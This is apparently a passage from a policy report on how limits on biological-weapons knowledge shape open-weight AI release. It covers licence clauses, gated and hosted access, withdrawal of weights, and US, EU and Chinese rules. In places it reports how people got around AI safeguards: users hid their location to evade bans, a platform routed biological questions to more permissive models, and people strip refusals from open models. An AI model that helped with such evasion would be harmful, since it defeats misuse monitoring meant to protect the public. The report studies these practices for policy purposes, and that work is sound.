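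In 2025 McDuff and colleagues described use restrictions as untested in court, and no developer appears to have publicly sued anyone over a weapons clause since. The allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models despite its licence suggest that suing would be hard. Meta would have had to identify the users, prove what they had done and find a court whose judgment they would obey.

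### One clause and four users

Llama 4's biological clause would affect four kinds of user quite differently.

A biotechnology company that builds Llama 4 into its research software is the easiest kind of user to bind, because it has a known address, assets to lose and lawyers who read licences. It will probably repeat the restriction in its own contracts and turn away a customer who seems to want a weapon. The clause may even make the company too cautious, because Meta's policy prohibits activities "subject to" the 1989 Act, and its lawyers could worry that this covers lawful vaccine research on a dangerous pathogen. The company might then choose a model with an Apache licence to avoid the question.

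A university would face similar uncertainty, which is presumably why Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for researchers and institutions unsure whether the licence permits their use. A university's location can matter more than its research. For the Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text, Meta grants no rights to individuals domiciled in the European Union, so a virologist living in Paris may not use them directly for any purpose. The clause on biological weapons adds little to the biosafety rules and funding conditions that a university laboratory already follows. The university also may not know what its students download at home.

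A site that redistributes Llama 4 isn't building a weapon, but Meta's policy also prohibits users from allowing others to build one with the model. The site cannot see what people do with a file after downloading it. It can keep Meta's notice on the page and remove a modified copy if Meta or someone else complains, though other sites may still have that copy.

The weapons clause in Meta's licence is least effective against the people it is mainly meant to stop. Someone can get the weights from a third party without giving a name or reading Meta's terms. If that person starts work on a weapon, Meta will probably never find out. If the police find out first, they will bring criminal charges, and the breach of Meta's licence will hardly matter.

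### What a clause adds to the criminal law

Weapons clauses still have some value. Chae and colleagues argue that use policies can establish shared expectations even when nobody can enforce them in court. Respectable companies generally follow the terms they accept, and an employee who objects to a project can cite the clause. A hosting site can also use it as a reason to remove a model without writing its own rule.

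If victims of an attack sued the developer, it could also cite the clause as evidence that it had tried to prevent such use. On its own, the clause would be weak evidence of care, because it takes minutes to write and the developer knows how hard it is to enforce. A court would have more reason to look at how the developer tested the model and what safeguards it applied.

The main objection is that developing biological weapons is already a serious crime, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment in the United States. Someone prepared to risk that will not be deterred by the possibility of losing a Llama licence.

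A licence can add more where the conduct is still legal. Removing a model's refusals and publishing the result is generally not a crime, but it could give many people access to dangerous help. Meta prohibits Llama 4 users from removing its safety measures, and Google's old Gemma policy has a similar rule. Either company could ask a site to take down an altered copy before anyone had used it for a weapon. Google gave up this basis for complaint when it switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, because that licence has no such rule. The ban on removing safeguards is more useful against altered copies than the weapons clause, but a strict reading would also forbid the work of independent researchers, who need to remove refusals to find out what a model can do.

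## Withholding, gating and withdrawing weights

A weapons clause in a licence does little to stop a determined attacker, so a developer that takes a biological limit seriously may have to change who gets the weights. It has several options between releasing the weights publicly and keeping the model to itself. Özcan and colleagues wanted developers to choose among these options based on how safe a model had proved to be, not out of habit or ideology.

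### From a short delay to no release

The table lists the main options, starting with the least restrictive.

| Option | What the developer still controls | What it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Everything until the release date | Everything afterwards | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
| Publishing only a smaller or older model | Its best model | The published model | Meta's Muse Glimmer |
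| Weights on application | Who receives a copy from the developer | Monitoring, updates and what recipients do with the file | Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 |
| Hosted access with identity checks | Monitoring, refusals, updates and bans | Little, unless users disguise themselves or someone steals the weights | Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| No release | Everything, unless someone steals the weights | Nothing | The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI made dangerous for testing |

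Delaying the release of a model's weights helps only if someone uses the time to strengthen defences. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. A delay of a few weeks probably gives less protection against biological misuse than against hacking, because a software company can often repair a flaw within days, while vaccines and other defences against a biological attack take much longer to prepare.

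A developer can publish a smaller or older model while withholding the weights of its strongest one. The published model still needs separate testing, because a small model may have learned much from a larger one. An older model is easier to assess because the developer has already seen how people try to misuse it on a hosted service.

If people have to apply for the weights, the developer can check who they are and what they want to do. But it controls only the first copy, so one careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights where anyone could download them.

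Hosted access avoids that problem because users never receive the file. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) points out that every request to a closed model passes through a system the company controls, so the company can keep records and look for suspicious patterns. Identity checks make those records more useful by linking them to real people.

### What a host can see and stop

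Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account of what a developer can do about biological misuse of a model it hosts. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform for biological weapons development.

The report describes five cases involving working scientists. Anthropic was concerned because their research could also have helped someone make a weapon, and because they or their suppliers had hidden their locations to get around its ban on use in certain regions. Some also had links to state or military institutions. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

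In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research involved changing a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found that the request had come from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists disguised access to AI models. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network that disguised the users' location, and informed other AI companies and government authorities.

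In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Anthropic's filters kept this work off its more capable models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic estimated that these gave mostly clerical help, though nobody outside the company has checked that estimate. The developer of an open-weight model could not have confined the researcher to weaker models in this way.

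Hosting did not solve the problem completely. The operator of the disguised platform returned within days, and it also changed its software to send biological questions to other companies' more permissive models. Some of its users continued to reach Claude through services that kept no record of their conversations, which left Anthropic with less to investigate.

Three of the cases show how hard it is for a filter to judge a user's purpose. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the research aimed to weaken the virus, although the same findings could help someone strengthen it. In the other two cases, scientists used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let most of this work through.

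Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells hosted access. But its own reported failures support the conclusion, because a host that does not know who its users are has to guess their purpose from what they type.

### Why a developer cannot take weights back

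When a developer withdraws an open-weight model, it removes the official files and may ask hosting sites and cloud companies to do the same. Programs that automatically download the model stop working, but existing copies are unaffected.

In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published the model WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because they had forgotten to complete a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights and reposted them, so the model remained available.

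Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* similarly concluded that withdrawing a model after its release would have "no practical effect", since copies would remain online. That fairly describes the effect on a determined attacker, but not on a casual one. If the developer said it had withdrawn the model because of biological risk, a determined attacker would also know which model to look for.

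Withdrawal might work a little better for a very large model, because few individuals could run one at home. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (The Wire China, 2026), and the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). But a cloud company outside the developer's control could keep offering the model, and someone could use a copy to train a smaller one that runs on cheaper equipment.

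### How to tell whether biology was the reason

Keeping weights private protects a developer's revenue, makes its model harder to copy and limits biological misuse, so the decision alone is poor evidence of the motive. The best evidence that biological risk was the motive would be a case where a developer with a record of open release found that a model exceeded its biological threshold, withheld the weights and gave the test result as its reason. There appears to be no public case like this.

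OpenAI's gpt-oss is the closest example of a limit on biological-weapons knowledge affecting an open release. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release so that the company could run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", because it could not withdraw the weights once they were out. He did not mention biology, but the worst-case tests that OpenAI later published covered biology and hacking, so biological risk was probably part of the reason.

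OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay. Altman had already postponed the release in June, saying that the researchers had done something unexpected. Moonshot AI published its strong Kimi K2 model on the day he announced the second delay, which gave OpenAI a reason to want a better model. There is no direct evidence that Kimi K2 affected the date.

OpenAI's biological threshold applied to gpt-oss, and OpenAI clearly wanted to publish the weights. The model did not reach the threshold even after hostile training, so OpenAI released it on 5 August. The limit therefore led to testing and perhaps a few weeks' delay. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have cancelled the release, filtered the training data more heavily or published a weaker model if the model had reached the threshold.

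OpenAI never published the weights of o3, although it had judged the model to be below its High threshold in biology. It did release the weights of gpt-oss, which was also below that threshold, so biological capability can hardly explain why o3 stayed closed. A more likely reason is that OpenAI sells access to its leading models, and publishing one would let other companies sell the same service or use it to train a competitor.

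### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta is a better case for testing whether limits on biological-weapons knowledge affect open release, because it had published the weights of its main Llama models for years. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first model in a year, but kept the weights closed, which *Life After Llama* describes as a change of strategy. Under its earlier policy, Meta would probably have published them.

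Meta had signalled such a change in July 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He did not mention biological weapons.

Meta's biological limits also applied to its new model, Muse Spark. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the residual risks of using the model within the Meta AI service to be acceptable. These are the risks that remain after safeguards, including some that work only on a hosted service. The finding therefore explains why Meta was willing to offer the service, but it does not show whether the weights would have been safe to release.

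Revenue is at least as plausible a reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Claw Times, relaying a CNBC report, wrote that selected partners had private access to the model and that Meta planned to sell access more widely, which would bring in money that free Llama downloads did not. It also quoted Meta as hoping to open-source future versions. Those versions would presumably be more capable, so a fixed biological limit was probably not Meta's main reason, unless the company expected to make them safer first.

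Meta may also have wanted to make copying harder. A competitor with a model's weights can generate as many training examples as it can afford, and the developer has no account to ban. Keeping a model closed only slows copying down. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic found and disrupted copying campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese laboratories, some of which used networks of fake accounts.

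In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark to run on consumer hardware (Meta, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, 2026). DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* reports that Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, and that the model was not advanced enough to count as frontier AI under Meta's safety framework.

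Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling an advanced model can pass on abilities that help with dangerous biology, even when the training examples contain little about the subject. Meta therefore could not assume that the smaller model, Muse Glimmer, was safe. According to IT-Online, Meta assessed it for open release before publishing it.

Either a limit on biological-weapons knowledge or a commercial motive could explain Meta's choice of which model to publish. Under such a limit, Meta would open a model that was safely below it and keep closer control of a stronger one. It would do much the same to make money, giving away the small model to attract developers and charging for the large one. The evidence for a biological motive would be stronger if Meta had tested Muse Spark as an open model and reported that it failed, or if it later opened a model of similar value after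 removing dangerous biological knowledge.

Legal exposure can also lead a developer to limit a release, though there is little sign that it was the deciding factor in this case. Meta's exclusion of people in the European Union from part of the Llama 4 licence was presumably a response to European law rather than biological risk, because a weapon maker outside the EU could still use the model.

### AlphaFold 3

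AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, including drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet. When the two published a paper on the model in May 2024, outside scientists could use it only through a website that limited how many predictions they could make each day and which molecules they could study. Many scientists objected that they could not check the work or build on it. In November 2024 Google DeepMind published the code and began offering the weights, for non-commercial use, to academic researchers who applied.

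The access rules fit a commercial motive better than a biosecurity one, although Google DeepMind did consider biological risk and consulted more than 50 experts, including biosecurity specialists, before the launch. The rules exclude drug companies, however strong their security is, and forbid researchers from using the model's predictions to train a similar one. Rules meant mainly to prevent weapons work would depend more on what applicants planned to study and how well they could protect the weights.

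No public evidence shows that AlphaFold 3 reached a biological capability threshold. The month Google DeepMind began accepting applications for AlphaFold 3's weights, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, an open model with similar accuracy, for commercial and academic use. After that, restricting AlphaFold 3's weights could still protect Isomorphic's business, but it could do much less to stop an attacker from getting similar capabilities.

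### Cases from 2026

No developer appears to have publicly given biological risk as its main reason for withholding a general-purpose model's weights in 2026, or for withdrawing weights it had already published. A company could have cancelled an open release privately, and it might not want to tell investors or possible litigants that its model was dangerous. Still, the public record gives little evidence that concern about biological weapons was already stopping developers from publishing model weights.

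In 2026, biological risk most clearly affected models that were going to be closed anyway. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest models would meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that block a wide range of biological questions, including some with legitimate uses.

Concerns about hacking have affected who can use a model more visibly than concerns about biology have. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and made it available to selected organisations for defensive security work. Developers have direct evidence from real AI-assisted attacks that hacking ability is dangerous, whereas for biology they have to rely mostly on tests and ambiguous cases like the five Anthropic described.

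### Chinese developers and Beijing

Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable. A policy change at a few Chinese companies would therefore affect the supply of open weights more than anything Anthropic or OpenAI did.

These companies have good business reasons to release their weights. Webster argues that open release brings them attention, which helps them attract investment and staff, and that users of Alibaba's Qwen models may later buy its cloud services. Chinese developers also have too few advanced chips to serve all their users while training new models, and users who download the weights can run them on their own hardware. But Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because they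 give their main product away.

The Chinese government has so far allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster reasons that it could have stopped them, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. That is probably right, though officials may not have known how much the models could help with biology. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged open source in a speech that also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster takes this as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance the two aims.

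By then, China's commerce ministry had begun to discuss restrictions with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. They discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The reasons were national security and control of valuable technology.

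In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that would cover the weights of some of the most advanced Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a ministry spokesperson cited the risk that hostile groups could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) classifies the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property rather than state security. The wider package includes biomedical technologies such as gene-therapy platforms, but the ministry did not cite biological weapons as a reason for controlling AI.

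The proposal would not necessarily end open release. The ministry promised simpler procedures for open-source exports and exempted technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final, so the proposal could briefly increase the supply of open weights. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports a 22 October announcement by an account affiliated with Chinese state media that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The controls would still not cover online access from abroad, so a company that wants to avoid delays could still find hosting more attractive than publishing.

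Alibaba has gone furthest towards closing its best models. It had kept its top model private by April 2026, before the reported meetings. Transpacifica attributes this to business strategy, since DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai kept publishing models. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. They describe the decision alongside other companies' efforts to limit hacking ability, but quote no explanation from Alibaba. The earlier decision suggests revenue was at least part of the reason for the later one.

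Other Chinese companies reduced the dangerous ability in the model itself. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing such material from the training data was a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness.

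Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking ability, "and soon the bio ability", would become strong enough to do real harm. If Chinese developers treat biology as they have treated hacking, most will probably try to weaken the dangerous ability before they stop publishing their models. A biological limit would then lead them to close their models only if that failed, or if the filtering made the models so much worse at ordinary biology that customers went elsewhere.

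## Laws and proposals that set conditions on release

A law could bind every developer, whereas a company can change its own limit on biological-weapons knowledge and its rivals can ignore it. But no government appears to have stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights because of its biological capabilities. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open-weight models for dangers but not restricting their release for the time being. Most rules since then have called for developers to test their models, report on them or explain their decisions.

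The table compares the main rules and agreements. All are in force except New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Does it cover biological risk? | Does it cover open weights? | What must a developer do? | Can the developer comply and still publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | No, it concerns hacking | Officials exempted them in August 2026 | Nothing, but it may offer a model for review | Yes |
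| CAISI testing agreements (US) | Yes | If the developer agrees | Give CAISI access to models | Yes |
| White House accord (US) | Yes | Several signatories publish weights | Set up internal controls and outside audits | Yes |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Yes, for the largest models | Publish safety plans and reports | Yes, unless its own safety plan forbids it |
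| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, with a partial exemption for less risky models | Assess and reduce serious risks | Only if the risk stays acceptable once users can alter the model |
| China's rules on public AI services | Mainly in non-binding guidance | They regulate the service more than the download | Pass a security assessment and register | Yes |

### Voluntary reviews in the United States

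Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological virus but had mediocre hacking capabilities would not qualify. The order mentions neither biology nor open weights.

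Officials briefed AI companies on the review process on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the process would exempt open models. Mitchell (2026) added in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials might include them later. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered. There is no public sign that the exemption has ended.

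Ending it would do little about biological risk, because the tests would still be about hacking. Developers would also still be free to publish. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that the government has no veto and that companies keep control of their release dates. But the law firm expects that parts of the arrangement could be added to government purchasing rules, giving companies that sell to the government a financial reason to take part.

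CAISI's testing agreements cover biology. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and its tests of both companies' models later that year included biological capabilities. An open-weight developer could sign a similar agreement, let CAISI test a model, and publish the weights whatever the result. CAISI can also test published weights without an agreement, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then a bad result comes too late to keep the model out of circulation.

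Six companies made broader promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists biosecurity among the areas in which they agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment. The signatories include Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, all of which have published model weights. They cannot monitor copies on other people's computers, so for open models this promise can cover only training and the copies they host.

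The companies that signed the AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor might object to a dangerous release, but a company could go ahead anyway, because the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

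### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which the legal reference site Counsel Stack reproduces, includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework.

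SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models or forbid their release. Each large developer sets its own risk thresholds, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Meta rated an open model "high" for biological risk and released it without the safeguards its policy requires, California could sue Meta, whereas a purely voluntary policy would leave enforcement to Meta.

How much SB 53 restrains a developer depends on what the developer has promised. A company that commits to a precise biological threshold takes on more legal risk than one with a vague policy, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague. Developers can also relax their frameworks if they publish the new version and explain the change.

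New York's RAISE Act now resembles California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule might have required a developer to keep a model's weights private if its safeguards would not survive publication. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the rule. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws. It describes a federal bill that would override parts of all three. None of the three state laws appears to require a developer to close a model unless the developer's own framework does.

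The computing threshold also leaves out some capable open models. Researchers commonly estimate the computation used in training like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of California's threshold. In OpenAI's tests, Kimi K2 did about as well on long questions about biological threats as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately made dangerous. Biological design models also tend to fall below the threshold. Training the largest version of Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

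### The European Union

The EU's AI Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act waives this requirement if the developer publishes the model under a free and open-source licence, though the developer must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise the model's training data.

A developer can probably forbid weapons work in its licence without losing the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out some licence restrictions, such as bans on commercial use, but accept proportionate ones on uses that would seriously threaten public safety. The EU is more lenient on this point than the Open Source Initiative.

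The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, so it would be over the European threshold but under the Californian one. Kimi K2 would be under both, although the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach.

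The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter must always consider whether a model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. They may put the model on the market only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

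The Code calls for safeguards that can withstand attack, including hostile fine-tuning, and takes into account how the developer plans to release the model. A developer could therefore filter the training data, run a worst-case test like OpenAI's, and publish the weights if the results were good enough. If fine-tuning restored too much dangerous ability, the developer could still offer the model as a hosted service with filters, but publishing the weights would be hard to reconcile with the Code. The EU's rules are the only ones now in force that could plausibly lead a developer to withhold weights because of a bad result on a biological test.

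Even here, developers have considerable freedom because they write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge their judgement, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After a withdrawal order, people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, early notice is especially relevant for open-source models because measures are harder to apply after release.

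Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused in July 2025, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but have to show compliance another way.

A developer can also avoid much of this by excluding the EU from its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company brings the model into the EU as part of its own product, the second company takes on the provider's duties. Meta uses a clause of this kind, refusing to license some Llama 4 models to people in the EU. European rules can therefore lead a developer to tighten its licence, but excluding the EU would stop an attacker no better than a clause against weapons use does.

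### China's rules

China regulates AI mainly through the services that people use. Under interim measures from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must control what the service produces, and services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register. Developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have these duties when they run chatbots, but they can meet them and still publish the same models' weights. The tests that support registration concentrate on political and other unlawful content, so passing them is little evidence about a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

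The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee first published in September 2024, advised developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data. A revised version in 2025 again listed the spread of weapons knowledge as a risk and discussed the dangers of open-source models. The framework is not binding, and the data filtering it recommends is the measure most compatible with open release. Chinese developers could still publish their weights if the government made filtering compulsory. The export controls that China's commerce ministry proposed in October would affect open release more directly, but the ministry did not justify them on biological grounds.

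### Bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would count releasing a model's weights as a "substantial modification" if the release called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. For example, if Meta first offered Muse Spark as a service and later released its weights, it might have to publish a new assessment before the weights or alongside them.

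The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers biological weapons only if the model gives help that is "not publicly available". The bill separately excludes information that people can find in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion suggests that a developer could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's open model. But the words "not publicly available" leave some doubt, since help from a model that anyone can download is arguably public already. Unless Congress settles this, each open release could weaken the case against the next.

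Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their risk controls. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could allow an open release with some biological risk if the benefits were large enough, but the assessor would have to weigh everyday convenience and useful research against a small chance of mass death.

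The commerce secretary could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. These limits protect companies from an open-ended ban, but they suit hosted models better than open weights because a developer can repair a hosted model during a suspension. A dangerous open model would be just as dangerous 90 days later unless the developer retrained it, and an order issued after publication would not affect copies already downloaded.

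The word "imminent" is also hard to apply to published weights, because someone might misuse them years after their release, when better tools have made them more useful. The secretary would need to act before publication, but might have little evidence at that point that any attack was close.

The bill could even give developers a reason to choose permissive licences. It requires them to report "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of learning about it. Apache 2.0 authorises everyone to modify a model, whereas Meta's Llama 4 terms prohibit removing its safety measures. On a literal reading, a developer with terms like Meta's would have to report altered copies it heard about, while one that used Apache 2.0 would not. Congress could easily correct this by defining "unauthorized".

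Other proposals would restrict open release more severely:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would require covered companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes this as a duty to maintain a "technical capability". No developer has that capability for downloaded weights, so the bill could amount to a ban on publishing covered models unless it applies only to copies that the company runs.
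- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers above a computing threshold submit to evaluation by the Department of Energy before deployment, as Biometric Update reports. An open-weight developer could comply by having the model evaluated first.
- Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that it is still a framework and that she has not introduced a bill.
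- Senator Mark Warner has proposed testing led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, along with a ban on software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The ban would target people who strip refusals from open models, and it could also catch researchers who do so to test them.

None of these is close to becoming law. In early September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since been reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. On 19 November three other representatives, from both parties, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act that includes safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The act would let states adopt stronger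 protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors had not yet published a bill.

Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected broad AI legislation and could veto what they pass.

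### What OpenAI has endorsed

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argued that the rules should depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier. He did not want safety policy to become "open-weights policy by another name". He expected such rules not to affect most open models, because they compete on cost and control.

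Rules of this kind would spare small developers from paying for tests that their models don't need. But Lehane also predicted that open models would increasingly approach the current frontier. If the law covers only the most advanced models at the time, an open model that matches today's best closed models two years from now could be exempt, even though it would be as useful to an attacker as those models are now. A fixed biological threshold would avoid this, but it would cover more developers each year.

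A week later OpenAI endorsed three federal bills on biology that were still before Congress. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* lists them as the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the SCALE Biology Act. The SCALE bill concerns standards and calibration for engineering biology, according to Infobae's *OpenAI respalda proyectos de ley en EEUU sobre IA* (2026). As their names suggest, the bills deal with biological data and technical standards. Better standards could help evaluators and defenders, but nothing in the public accounts of the endorsement suggests that the bills would set conditions on releasing a model.

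OpenAI also supported the part of the FRONTIER Act that requires independent assessment. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company did not endorse the bill as a whole. So OpenAI has asked for outside checks on the largest developers, but not for Congress to stop anyone from publishing weights.

### Mandatory testing

Anthropic wants the government to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. Its chief executive, Amodei, argues for using tests to determine whether a particular open model is dangerous and whether its developer can make it safe, instead of deciding in advance whether open weights are good or bad.

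The case for this proposal rests largely on biological risk. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise even in the best case. If he is right, society could not count on repairing the damage after a bad release, so the problem would have to be found before publication. A test also burdens developers less than a ban, since they can publish models that pass.

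Anthropic's draft bill would give the government limited power to block releases. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill builds on an earlier company framework, whose rules would apply only to developers that build very large models and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. To block a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Requiring a judge's approval guards against political misuse of the power, but a near-term risk from open weights could be as hard to prove here as under the FRONTIER Act.

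The main objection to mandatory testing is its limited reach. If the United States required tests and China did not, an attacker could download a Chinese model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would also suffer from an attack. Until testing is global, the burden would fall mainly on developers within reach of American courts. The effectiveness of even a worldwide rule would depend on the quality of the tests.

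Anthropic sells closed models, so rules that burden its open competitors could help its business. But the proposal would also apply to Anthropic, which already pays for much of the testing it would require. A fair law would need to let open-weight developers comply by showing that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. A law that required safeguards that work only on a hosted service would effectively ban open release.

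### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues proposed tiers under which a developer may share a model more widely the safer it has proved to be. A government could write these tiers into law, or developers could adopt them voluntarily.

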